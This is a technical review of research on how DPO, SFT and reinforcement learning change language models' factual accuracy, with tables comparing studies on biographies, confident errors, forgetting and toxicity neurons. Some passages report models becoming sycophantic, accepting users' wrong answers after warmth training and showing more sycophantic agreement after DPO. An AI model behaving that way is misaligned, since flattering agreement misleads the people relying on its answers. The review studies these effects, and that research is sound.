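Suppose a model answers 100 short questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. After one kind of training, it gets 50 right and 50 wrong. After another, it gets 50 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer the other 35. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent in both cases, but the model that sometimes declines misleads people far less often.

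A long answer, such as a biography, scores 67 per cent if it has 20 correct claims and 10 errors, and 60 per cent if it has 30 correct claims and 20 errors. The second version contains more information but twice as many errors.

Some tests can't detect all three changes. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics. The model must pick one of the options, so the test can't detect whether it has started refusing questions or writing longer answers.

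### Longer biographies with more errors

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how ordinary chat training affected Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then had the resulting SFT model write several answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and score them for helpfulness, and they used DPO to train it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. A judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 72.9 per cent of the time.

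The table shows how the same models did on biographies of 183 people. The pretrained model's prompt included five example biographies because the model hadn't been trained to follow requests without examples. The last row is Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, trained on private data with RLHF instead of DPO.

| Model | Correct claims | Errors | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
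| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Meta's chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

SFT lowered the score by 8.4 points and DPO by another 2.4, so most of the loss came before preference training began. DPO looks worse when judged by the number of errors. It added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 errors to the average biography, so about 70 per cent of the extra claims were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of all claims in the SFT model's biographies.

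The results were better on other factual requests. On 241 requests for facts from AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions, DPO raised the score from 38.6 to 41.6 per cent. On FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy requests, it raised correct claims per answer from 21.2 to 28.1 and errors only from 25.8 to 26.8, so the share of all claims that were correct rose from 45 to 51 per cent. The FAVA score still fell from 54.4 to 52.9 per cent. This fall is misleading because the score averages the percentage of correct claims in each answer, so an answer with three claims counts as much as one with fifty.

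Lin and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA by comparing the wording of their answers with reference answers. DPO lowered one measure of overlap from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised another from 0.20 to 0.54. They attributed these changes to the DPO model's longer answers, so we can learn little about its accuracy from this test.

Lin and colleagues saw their largest fall in accuracy when they trained a model to prefer more accurate answers. Llama 2 7B's biographies scored 39.1 per cent when it worked alone and 55.4 per cent when it could consult retrieved documents. The researchers then ran DPO with the biographies written with documents as the chosen answers and those written without them as the rejected answers. After this training, the model scored only 23.5 per cent without documents, and its errors per biography had risen from 22.0 to 34.9.

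### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style makes models less accurate. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing the meaning or facts. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten answers, from Llama 3.1 8B (the smallest) to GPT-4o (the largest).

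The factual tests covered trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. Models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The models trained to be warm had higher error rates than the original models, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The average increase was 7.4 points on plain questions, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The difference between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when they suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

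These figures mainly reflect wrong answers rather than refusals, which Ibrahim and colleagues left out of the analysis except on conspiracy theories, where they counted a refusal as correct. Warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, so extra claims can't explain the errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase only slightly, to 7.0 points.

They also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the answers to check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would also raise error rates. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The warm style, or something that came with it in the rewritten answers, therefore seems to have caused the increase in errors. Instructing the original models to be warm also tended to make them less accurate, but the losses were smaller and less consistent.

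Four of the five warm models scored about as well on MMLU as before, while Llama 8B dropped by 8.6 points. A model can therefore make noticeably more mistakes in conversation even when its MMLU score stays about the same.

This experiment used no preference pairs, so it tests fine-tuning for a particular style, not DPO. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who label preference data may reward warmth over correctness, in which case DPO could have a similar effect, but they didn't test this.

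### One preference goal after another

Developers often want to add a new goal to a model that has already had preference training. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested how this affects the earlier goal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one goal and then on another, using four datasets and training in both orders. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs for the earlier goal on which the trained model favoured the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did. The original model would score 50.

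| Dataset | Earlier goal | Later goal | After earlier goal | After later goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 |
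| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 |

The model partly lost the earlier preference in five of the eight cases, but its score never fell back to 50 per cent. It kept its preference for harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the training signal for harmlessness was very strong. In UltraFeedback the two goals supported each other, as training only on following instructions had already raised the honesty figure to 84.3 per cent.

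The averages don't show the differences between pairs. When helpfulness came first in HH-RLHF, the model's preference for the chosen answer weakened most on the pairs where it had been strongest. In UltraFeedback, the strongest preferences grew the most.

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the two goals pushed the model's weights in opposite directions. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. The average was between −0.007 and 0.028 in every case, so they found little evidence of direct conflict. However, the cosine was about as close to zero in UltraFeedback, where the goals helped each other, as in HH-RLHF, where they interfered, so it can't explain much about why some preferences faded. They also measured it only for the weights they had added to the model, about 1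 per cent of the total.

This is direct evidence that one round of DPO can undo part of another, but it isn't evidence about factual accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues scored stored pairs of answers and never asked the models to answer questions, so even the "honesty" figure shows only which of two existing answers a model favours.

### Evidence against a general loss

In the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, DPO and KTO kept the most factual accuracy on new tasks, which counts against a general loss of accuracy. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of answers it rated at least as factually good as the reference, with the tested models sampling at a temperature of 1.

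| Training | Instructions like the training data | AlpacaEval | Several instructions in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 |

DPO improved on SFT in all three columns, and its largest gains were on the unfamiliar instructions. But at a temperature of 0.1, where the models' answers vary much less, DPO's lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 5.7 points to 1.4.

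This kind of judging may favour long answers, because Janiak and colleagues define factuality as both accuracy and completeness, and the DPO and KTO models wrote less concisely than the SFT model. An answer with more correct facts and more errors could score well under this judging and badly on FActScore. Many of the instructions also don't ask for facts. Lin and colleagues had a model sort the roughly 800 AlpacaEval instructions, and it found only 241 that call for a factual answer. But their own DPO model improved by three points on those 241 when they checked each claim, so two very different scoring methods both showed a gain on AlpacaEval.

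Janiak and colleagues also tested summaries of Reddit posts, using a classifier that checks for claims the post doesn't support. At the lower temperature, between 82.8 and 83.2 per cent of summaries passed with each of the five training methods. Because the model is given the post, this test measures whether it stays faithful to a text, not whether it remembers facts.

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used 13 benchmarks, most of which test reasoning, mathematics or conversation. Mistral 7B scored 60.92 on MMLU after SFT and 59.88 after further training with DPO on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs. IPO, KTO and CPO also lowered the score, by one to two points.

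The difference was much larger when they started from Mistral's own chat model. The version they trained with DPO scored 68.22 on TruthfulQA, while one they trained with further SFT scored 49.46. Because this compares two ways of training the same model, it can't show how much of the difference was a gain from DPO and how much was a loss from SFT.

### Before and after the DPO stage

Training recipes for open models provide more direct evidence when they list scores from immediately before and after DPO. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares three SFT datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, each followed by DPO on the same preference data.

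| SFT data | MMLU, before and after DPO | MMLU-Pro, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 62.90, 62.09 | 28.73, 29.75 | 46.41, 56.28 |
| SmolTalk | 62.88, 63.30 | 31.76, 32.58 | 55.74, 62.45 |
| TuluTalk | 63.91, 62.58 | 30.17, 31.32 | 53.16, 61.67 |

The pretrained model scored 65.03 on MMLU, so SFT lowered its score by between one and two points. DPO lowered the score a little further in two of the three recipes and raised it in the other. DPO also raised the MMLU-Pro score by about one point in all three. The gains on TruthfulQA are much larger, but a model can improve on that test by avoiding popular misconceptions more often, without learning any new facts.

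DPO doesn't always help on TruthfulQA, though. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by about three points in the experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues.

MMLU scores also changed little in older recipes from the Allen Institute for AI. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which describes Tülu 2, found no significant change in MMLU after DPO, even in a model with 70 billion parameters, but answers became longer and performance in languages other than English fell. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the next version, reports that MMLU fell slightly during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO, from 68.7 to 68.2 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 83.3 to 83.1 for the one with 70 billion.

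These MMLU results do not rule out the kind of harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because four of their warm models also kept their MMLU scores. Tests in which the model writes its own answer are more informative, but fewer recipes include them. OLMo 3's recipe includes one, PopQA. As described earlier, the model's PopQA score rose during DPO and fell only afterwards, during reinforcement learning.

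### The results side by side

The table gives the change in each score in percentage points, and a minus sign always means less accurate answers. The rows marked DPO compare a model after DPO with the SFT model it started from. The other rows show the effects of SFT or reinforcement learning. No score in the DPO rows fell by more than three points. By comparison, Yuan and colleagues' Llama 3 lost 27 points on false-premise questions after DPO aimed at making biographies accurate.

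| Study | Model | Training goal | Method | Factual test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Helpfulness | DPO | Biographies | −2.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Helpfulness | DPO | AlpacaEval requests for facts | +3.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Helpfulness | DPO | FAVA | −1.5 |
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness and safety | DPO | AlpacaEval, against reference answers | +5.7 |
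| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B | General chat | DPO | MMLU | −1.0 |
| *Fixing It in Post* | Llama 3.1 8B | General chat | DPO | MMLU | −1.3 to +0.4 |
| *Fixing It in Post* | Llama 3.1 8B | General chat | DPO | TruthfulQA | +6.7 to +9.9 |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | General chat | DPO | TruthfulQA | −2.8 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B | General chat | DPO | PopQA | +4.8 |
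| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Following instructions | SFT | Biographies | −8.4 |
| *Fixing It in Post* | Llama 3.1 8B | General chat | SFT | MMLU | −2.2 to −1.1 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Five models | Warmth | SFT | Average of four tests | −7.4 |
| *Tulu 3* | Tülu 3 8B and 70B | Checkable tasks | Reinforcement learning | MMLU | −0.5 and −0.2 |

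## Why does training on one task change answers to unrelated questions?

After Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 on pairs of biographies, it got worse at answering short questions and at spotting false premises, although the pairs contained neither. Researchers have four main explanations for changes like this: all examples share the same weights, the training data may contain facts the model doesn't know, the model may learn features of the answers that are unrelated to quality, or training may move the model too far from where it started. Several of these can be true at once, but they predict different errors. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO.

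### Shared weights

An update on one example changes weights that the model also uses for every other prompt. Ren and Sutherland estimate the effect of a single update with this formula:

```
change in log π(· | x_o)  ≈  −η × A(x_o) × K(x_o, x_u) × G(x_u, y_u)
```

Here x_u is the training prompt, y_u is its answer, x_o is any other prompt and η is the step size. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. In SFT, it equals the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. K measures the two examples' similarity in the model, and it is large if weight changes that move one prompt's logits also move the other's. A depends on the model's current prediction for x_o and converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The formula ignores terms in η², so it is accurate only for small steps.

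Suppose a model trains to answer "Warsaw" to the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" The table shows the effect on a question about Curie's daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie, who was born in Paris. The numbers are invented, K is a single number, and the step size times K is 0.5.

| Answer | Marie Curie, before | Direction of update (−G) | Joliot-Curie, before | Joliot-Curie, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
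| Warsaw | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Paris | 0.70 | −0.7 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| London | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on a correct example has made the model answer the second question incorrectly. If K were zero, the probabilities of the answers to the second question wouldn't change.

The formula follows from calculus and applies to any network trained in small steps, so every other explanation also works through shared weights. A more specific claim is that the answer to one question can turn up in reply to another. Ren and Sutherland found signs of this when they tracked stored answers during SFT. Good answers that weren't in the training data became more likely at first and then less likely. But when they paired a prompt with the training answer to a different prompt, the probability of that answer kept rising. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* attributes the rise to two effects,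 one from training on the prompt's own example and one from training on the example that contains the answer. The second effect is stronger when the two prompts are similar.

Ren and Sutherland call this a hypothetical explanation of why a model might use facts from one answer to respond to another question. They measured the probabilities of stored answers, and an answer can become much more likely without becoming likely enough for the model to write it. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) examined models' written answers and found that, after SFT on all the weights, wrong words had often come from training examples about similar concepts. This happened less when they trained only a small set of added weights. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more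 likely even in irrelevant contexts.

DPO changes the picture because each pair has two gradients, one for each answer:

```
−η × A(x_o) × [ K(x_o, chosen) × G(chosen)  −  K(x_o, rejected) × G(rejected) ]
```

The gradients for the chosen and rejected answers both include the usual DPO weight. If an unrelated question is about equally similar to both answers, much of what the gradients have in common cancels, and the update depends mainly on how they differ. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, answers to other questions eventually became less likely, while the model's most likely next tokens gained probability. Their finding that a model borrows answers from other training questions therefore applies to SFT, and DPO doesn't simply continue the trend.

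If borrowing causes the errors, the wrong answers should contain names and phrases from the training data, and removing the examples with the largest K should remove particular errors. Ren and Sutherland found that two texts by the same language model can be very similar by this measure for the model being trained, even when their subjects are unrelated. K is hard to compute because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries for every pair of token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each answer, and even then the calculation fits in memory only with an approximation.

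### Facts the model doesn't know

Training a model on correct answers can still teach it to state things it doesn't know. For example, if a model has never learned where a small town is, training it to name the right county rewards it for guessing. It may then guess on other questions too.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using SFT on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, to measure how reliably the model could already answer it. They then trained the model on sets of equal size that differed in this reliability. The table gives accuracy on new questions, in per cent, when they stopped training at the best point and when they continued until the model had memorised the training set.

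| Facts in the training set | All questions, best point | All questions, memorised | Best-known facts, best point | Best-known facts, memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After memorising unknown facts, the model missed 44 per cent of the questions it had previously answered most reliably. It took longer to learn unknown facts, so most of the harm came late in training. When training was stopped at the best point, removing the unknown facts from a mixed training set made almost no difference.

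Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question left out of training. Learning unknown facts about where places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The effect was smaller than on the kinds of question used in training. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from how many known and unknown facts the model has learned. If unknown facts make up half the training set and the model learns them all, the formula implies a loss of about 4.2 points on familiar kinds of question and 1.5 points on the new kinds.

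Two other studies from 2024 suggest how this might happen. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues found that when a model can't answer a question, its response resembles the training answers to unfamiliar questions. If those answers are confident guesses, the model guesses confidently too. Ghosal and colleagues found that training on obscure facts made models less accurate, and proposed that it makes them attend less to the name in the question.

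In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) measured how far the damage spreads. They used SFT to train one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it knew and another on facts it didn't. Both sets came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the end of training. The similarity column compares each test's wording with that of the in-distribution test, where 1 means identical.

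| Test | Similarity | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on known facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | | 24.8 | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Other EntityQuestions | 0.86 | 28.9 | 36.6 | 7.7 |
| PopQA | 0.82 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 8.3 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 0.4 |

The gap persisted on similar questions and almost vanished on MMLU. With the chat version of Mistral 7B, the copy trained on unknown facts even scored about two points higher on MMLU. Gong and colleagues conclude that the gap fades as the test becomes less like the training data. But MMLU differs from the other tests in format as well as subject. A model that has learned to invent names has little chance to do so when it must pick one of four options, so it could still have the habit without any change in its MMLU score.

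The same thing can happen with preference pairs only if the chosen answers contain facts that are new to the model and the rejected answers lack them. Training must also make the model more likely to state those facts, and must continue long enough for the model to learn them. Gekhman and colleagues say their findings may apply to DPO but leave testing this to future work.

DPO may be bad at teaching facts to which the reference model assigns very low probability. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that the gradient weight on such pairs quickly shrinks towards zero. If β is 0.1 and training raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −100 to −40 while the rejected answer's stays the same, the implicit reward margin rises to 6 and the weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.0025. The pair then has almost no effect on training, although the model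 still has practically no chance of writing the chosen answer.

Yuan and colleagues' biography pairs don't meet these conditions well, because each model wrote its own chosen answers. Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as known if the model sometimes gets it right, and training on such facts gave them their best results. The pairs might still reward guessing, since the better of two biographies may be the one with luckier guesses. Lin and colleagues' DPO experiment is a closer match, because its chosen biographies drew on retrieved documents. The model's accuracy without documents fell sharply, as this explanation predicts, but the test was also on biographies, so it can't show whether the damage spreads to unrelated questions.

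### Features that have nothing to do with quality

The label on a preference pair doesn't show why one answer is better. Suppose the chosen answer is more accurate in 60 of 100 pairs and longer in 80. A model that learns only to prefer longer answers will rank 80 pairs correctly, while one that learns only to prefer accurate answers will rank 60. DPO's loss therefore favours learning to prefer longer answers, even if the labellers cared about accuracy.

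Features like length, confidence and agreement apply to almost any question, so they can easily carry over to new tasks. A model that has learned to write more may add false details to a complete answer, and one that has learned to agree may accept a false premise. Preference pairs might teach such features especially well because, as the DPO calculation above suggests, facts that appear in both answers largely cancel, while a difference in length remains.

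Models also seem to learn style with little training. When Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, the models mainly changed how they began sentences and took most of the content from pretraining. After full SFT on long, detailed answers, models often started correctly and then invented further details. Models trained on simplified versions of the same answers did this less. The warmth experiment described earlier is good evidence that style can affect factual accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone of the training answers but not their content. However, both studies used SFT rather than DPO.

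There is some evidence that DPO can strengthen such features. For example, sycophantic agreement rose during OLMo 3's DPO stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence on 22,267 short questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 0.95. Chat versions of five models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as the pretrained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose from 38 to 596. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but when given the same plain prompts as the pretrained versions, chat versions of three models still gave 4 to 14 times as many.

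These comparisons cover all the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. When Huang and colleagues applied only DPO to an SFT version of Llama 3.1, confident errors rose from 102 to 132. On Qwen3-8B, DPO didn't produce the same growth in confidence.

The same paper also offers a theorem about preference pairs on unfamiliar subjects. DPO keeps widening the margin between the chosen and rejected answers for every pair, whether or not the model knows the relevant facts. The paper infers from this that a model without those facts will lower the loss by becoming more certain. That is a plausible guess, but the gradient alone doesn't prove it.

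Greater confidence can't explain all the wrong answers. If training doubles every logit, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, but the top answer stays the same. Huang and colleagues always took the most likely token, so accuracy could fall only if training changed which token ranked first. Confidence matters more when a model can decline to answer, or when a developer uses its probabilities to spot mistakes.

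If irrelevant features cause the failures, the errors should depend more on the style a question invites than on its subject. Balancing those features across chosen and rejected answers should remove the errors, and reversing the imbalance should reverse the effect. Errors caused by unfamiliar facts would remain after balancing.

### Distance from the original model

How much a model forgets may depend less on what it learns than on how far training moves it from the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose measuring this distance as the KL divergence between the original and trained models, using only prompts from the new task. A developer could therefore track it during training without having data from the old tasks or knowing which abilities were at risk.

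In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO or SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested on six other benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. The models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks with little loss on the other benchmarks, even without a KL penalty. Those trained with SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more on the other benchmarks.

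To find out why, researchers ran many versions of a much smaller experiment. A simple network learned to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

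SFT usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but on the digit task, the network forgot less with SFT when Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that kept the KL divergence as small as possible. They explain the usual difference by saying that reinforcement learning changes how often the model gives answers it already produces, while SFT may pull it towards answers very unlike its own.

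The KL divergence they found most useful averages over the original model's answers, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's. Suppose the original model gives two answers with equal probability, and training changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 1.61 when averaged over the original model's answers and 0.64 when averaged over the trained model's. The first is larger because it heavily penalises training for almost eliminating an answer the original model gave half the time.

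For DPO, this version of the KL divergence equals the average fall in log-probability of the reference model's own answers. Likelihood displacement can therefore be a sign that the trained model has moved away from the reference model. In the earlier example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's by 13, while the loss improved. If such falls were typical of the reference model's answers, the KL divergence would be about 9, the average of the two.

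Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of SimPO, which is an offline preference method like DPO, but they didn't test DPO itself. On the chemistry questions, they compared SimPO with SFT and two online methods: GRPO and reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers. SimPO moved the model further from the original than either online method did and caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT, even though it also used bad answers. The online method that used only correct answers behaved like GRPO. This suggests that training on answers the model generates during training matters more than training against bad ones.

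SimPO is an imperfect substitute for DPO because it has no reference model, and Shenfeld and colleagues took its rejected answers from another model. A model trained with DPO might stay closer to its starting point, especially with a large β and pairs it wrote itself. Huang and colleagues found that SimPO lowered accuracy on their factual questions to 45.4 per cent, and they attribute DPO's greater stability to its reference model.

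If forgetting depends on KL divergence from the original model, two DPO models with the same divergence should forget roughly the same amount, whatever preference pairs they were trained on. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why a larger divergence damages old abilities. KL divergence may therefore be a useful warning sign of forgetting but not fully explain it.

### Which explanations have been tested with DPO?

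Huang and colleagues ran the closest test of DPO on short factual questions, training Mistral 7B-Instruct for ten passes through the preference data. They also trained a version with a cap on the margin between the two answers in each pair, so the model stopped learning from a pair once its margin reached the cap.

| Passes | DPO, accuracy (%) | DPO, confident errors | Capped, accuracy (%) | Capped, confident errors |
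|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6 | 1,630 | 47.6 | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 1,890 | 47.5 | 1,612 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 2,045 | 47.5 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8 | 2,409 | 47.6 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9 | 2,137 | 47.6 | 1,480 |

The longer ordinary DPO ran, the less accurate the model became, and the cap prevented almost all of the loss. This supports the idea that moving too far from the starting model does harm. But longer training would also strengthen irrelevant features and give the model more time to memorise unfamiliar facts, and a cap would limit both. The experiment did not compare different sets of pairs at the same KL divergence, which would be needed to isolate the effect of distance. Ten passes was also a deliberate stress test, and the first pass barely changed the number of confident errors from the 1,615 recorded before DPO.

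Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that distance isn't the only cause. As described earlier, adding trivia pairs to the biographies made the models better at short questions but worse at questions with false premises. If the extra training did harm only by moving the models further, both scores should have fallen, so the content or form of the pairs must have mattered too. The models may have learned to accept questions as asked, as the chosen answers to trivia questions do. This helps with ordinary questions but is the wrong response to a false premise.

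That would be the effect of an irrelevant feature, but Yuan and colleagues changed the subject, length and format of the pairs at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which one the models learned. They also didn't measure the KL divergence or check whether the wrong answers came from the biographies, as they would if the models had borrowed them. The DPO evidence on unfamiliar facts is limited to biographies. On factual questions outside the training task, DPO results therefore give some support to the explanations based on irrelevant features and distance, but the evidence for borrowed answers and unfamiliar facts still comes from SFT.

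## Is the knowledge lost, or does the model stop stating it?

If a model names the capital of Burkina Faso correctly before DPO and wrongly afterwards, training may have erased the fact from its weights, or the weights may still hold the fact but the model now gives another answer a higher probability. Test scores can't distinguish the two cases, because the answer is wrong in both.

If training erased the fact, researchers shouldn't be able to recover it by rewording the question, using a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representations), or briefly retraining the model on other facts, since those facts contain no clue to the name Ouagadougou. If the model has only stopped stating the fact, at least one of these methods should work.

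If every prompt fails, the fact may still be there, because researchers may have tried the wrong prompts. A correct answer can also mislead, because, as *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) warns, a prompt optimised on example facts can pick up new information from them. The answer may then come from those examples rather than from what the model had already stored.

Undamaged models also fail to state many facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes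 from the definitions, since a fact had to pass only one of two storage tests but all four knowledge tests. Even so, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

### What DPO changes inside a model

The most detailed studies of DPO's internal effects are about toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained a probe to detect toxicity and identified the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly in the probe's direction. DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text then cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

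The toxic neurons were still there after DPO, and their weights had hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the signal reaching these neurons, which made them less active. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven of the roughly 98,000 neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

This shows that the toxic neurons still worked after DPO, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by quietening them. Turning up neurons that promote swear words might make any model swear more. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether quietening these neurons explains the reduction by setting selected neurons in models that hadn't been through DPO to their average activity after DPO. The table gives toxicity scores.

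| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All neurons that lowered toxicity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small changes in activity across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the others changed in a way that increased it. In the multilingual experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues removed most toxicity by strongly suppressing 36 neurons. Suppressing toxic neurons can be enough, but in these four models DPO changed them too little to account for most of its effect.

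Both studies support the view that DPO hides toxic behaviour without removing it. They are weaker evidence about facts, for two reasons. First, toxicity is a single broad feature, so one shift in the model's internal signal can reduce it on almost any prompt, and any swear word counts as its return, but a fact has one right answer, which the model must pick out from thousands of similar names. Second, the preference pairs trained the models specifically to avoid toxicity, whereas losing a fact is a side effect of training. Yang and colleagues expect similar groups of neurons to appear when DPO trains a model to prefer factual text to misinformation, but they leave that to future work.

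The studies show that DPO can greatly change what a model writes while barely changing its weights. If the right answer was only slightly more likely than the next one, a small shift could reverse their order and leave the rest of what the model had learned about the subject in place.

### Stored facts before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mapped where a model stores factual knowledge. They gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one that differed only in the city. They then copied the internal representation of one token at one layer from the true statement into the false one. If this made the model more likely to judge the false statement true, that position carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated the test for every token and layer.

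The maps for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Representations copied from the pretrained model almost always worked in the chat model. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had added new representations while leaving the old ones usable. A probe trained to recognise true statements in the pretrained model scored within four points of the chat model's own probe on all six sets tested.

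These results are evidence against large-scale erasure, but each map is an average over 25 to 487 pairs of simple statements. A model could lose a few rare facts without visibly changing the average. Judging a statement that already contains the answer is also easier than recalling it.

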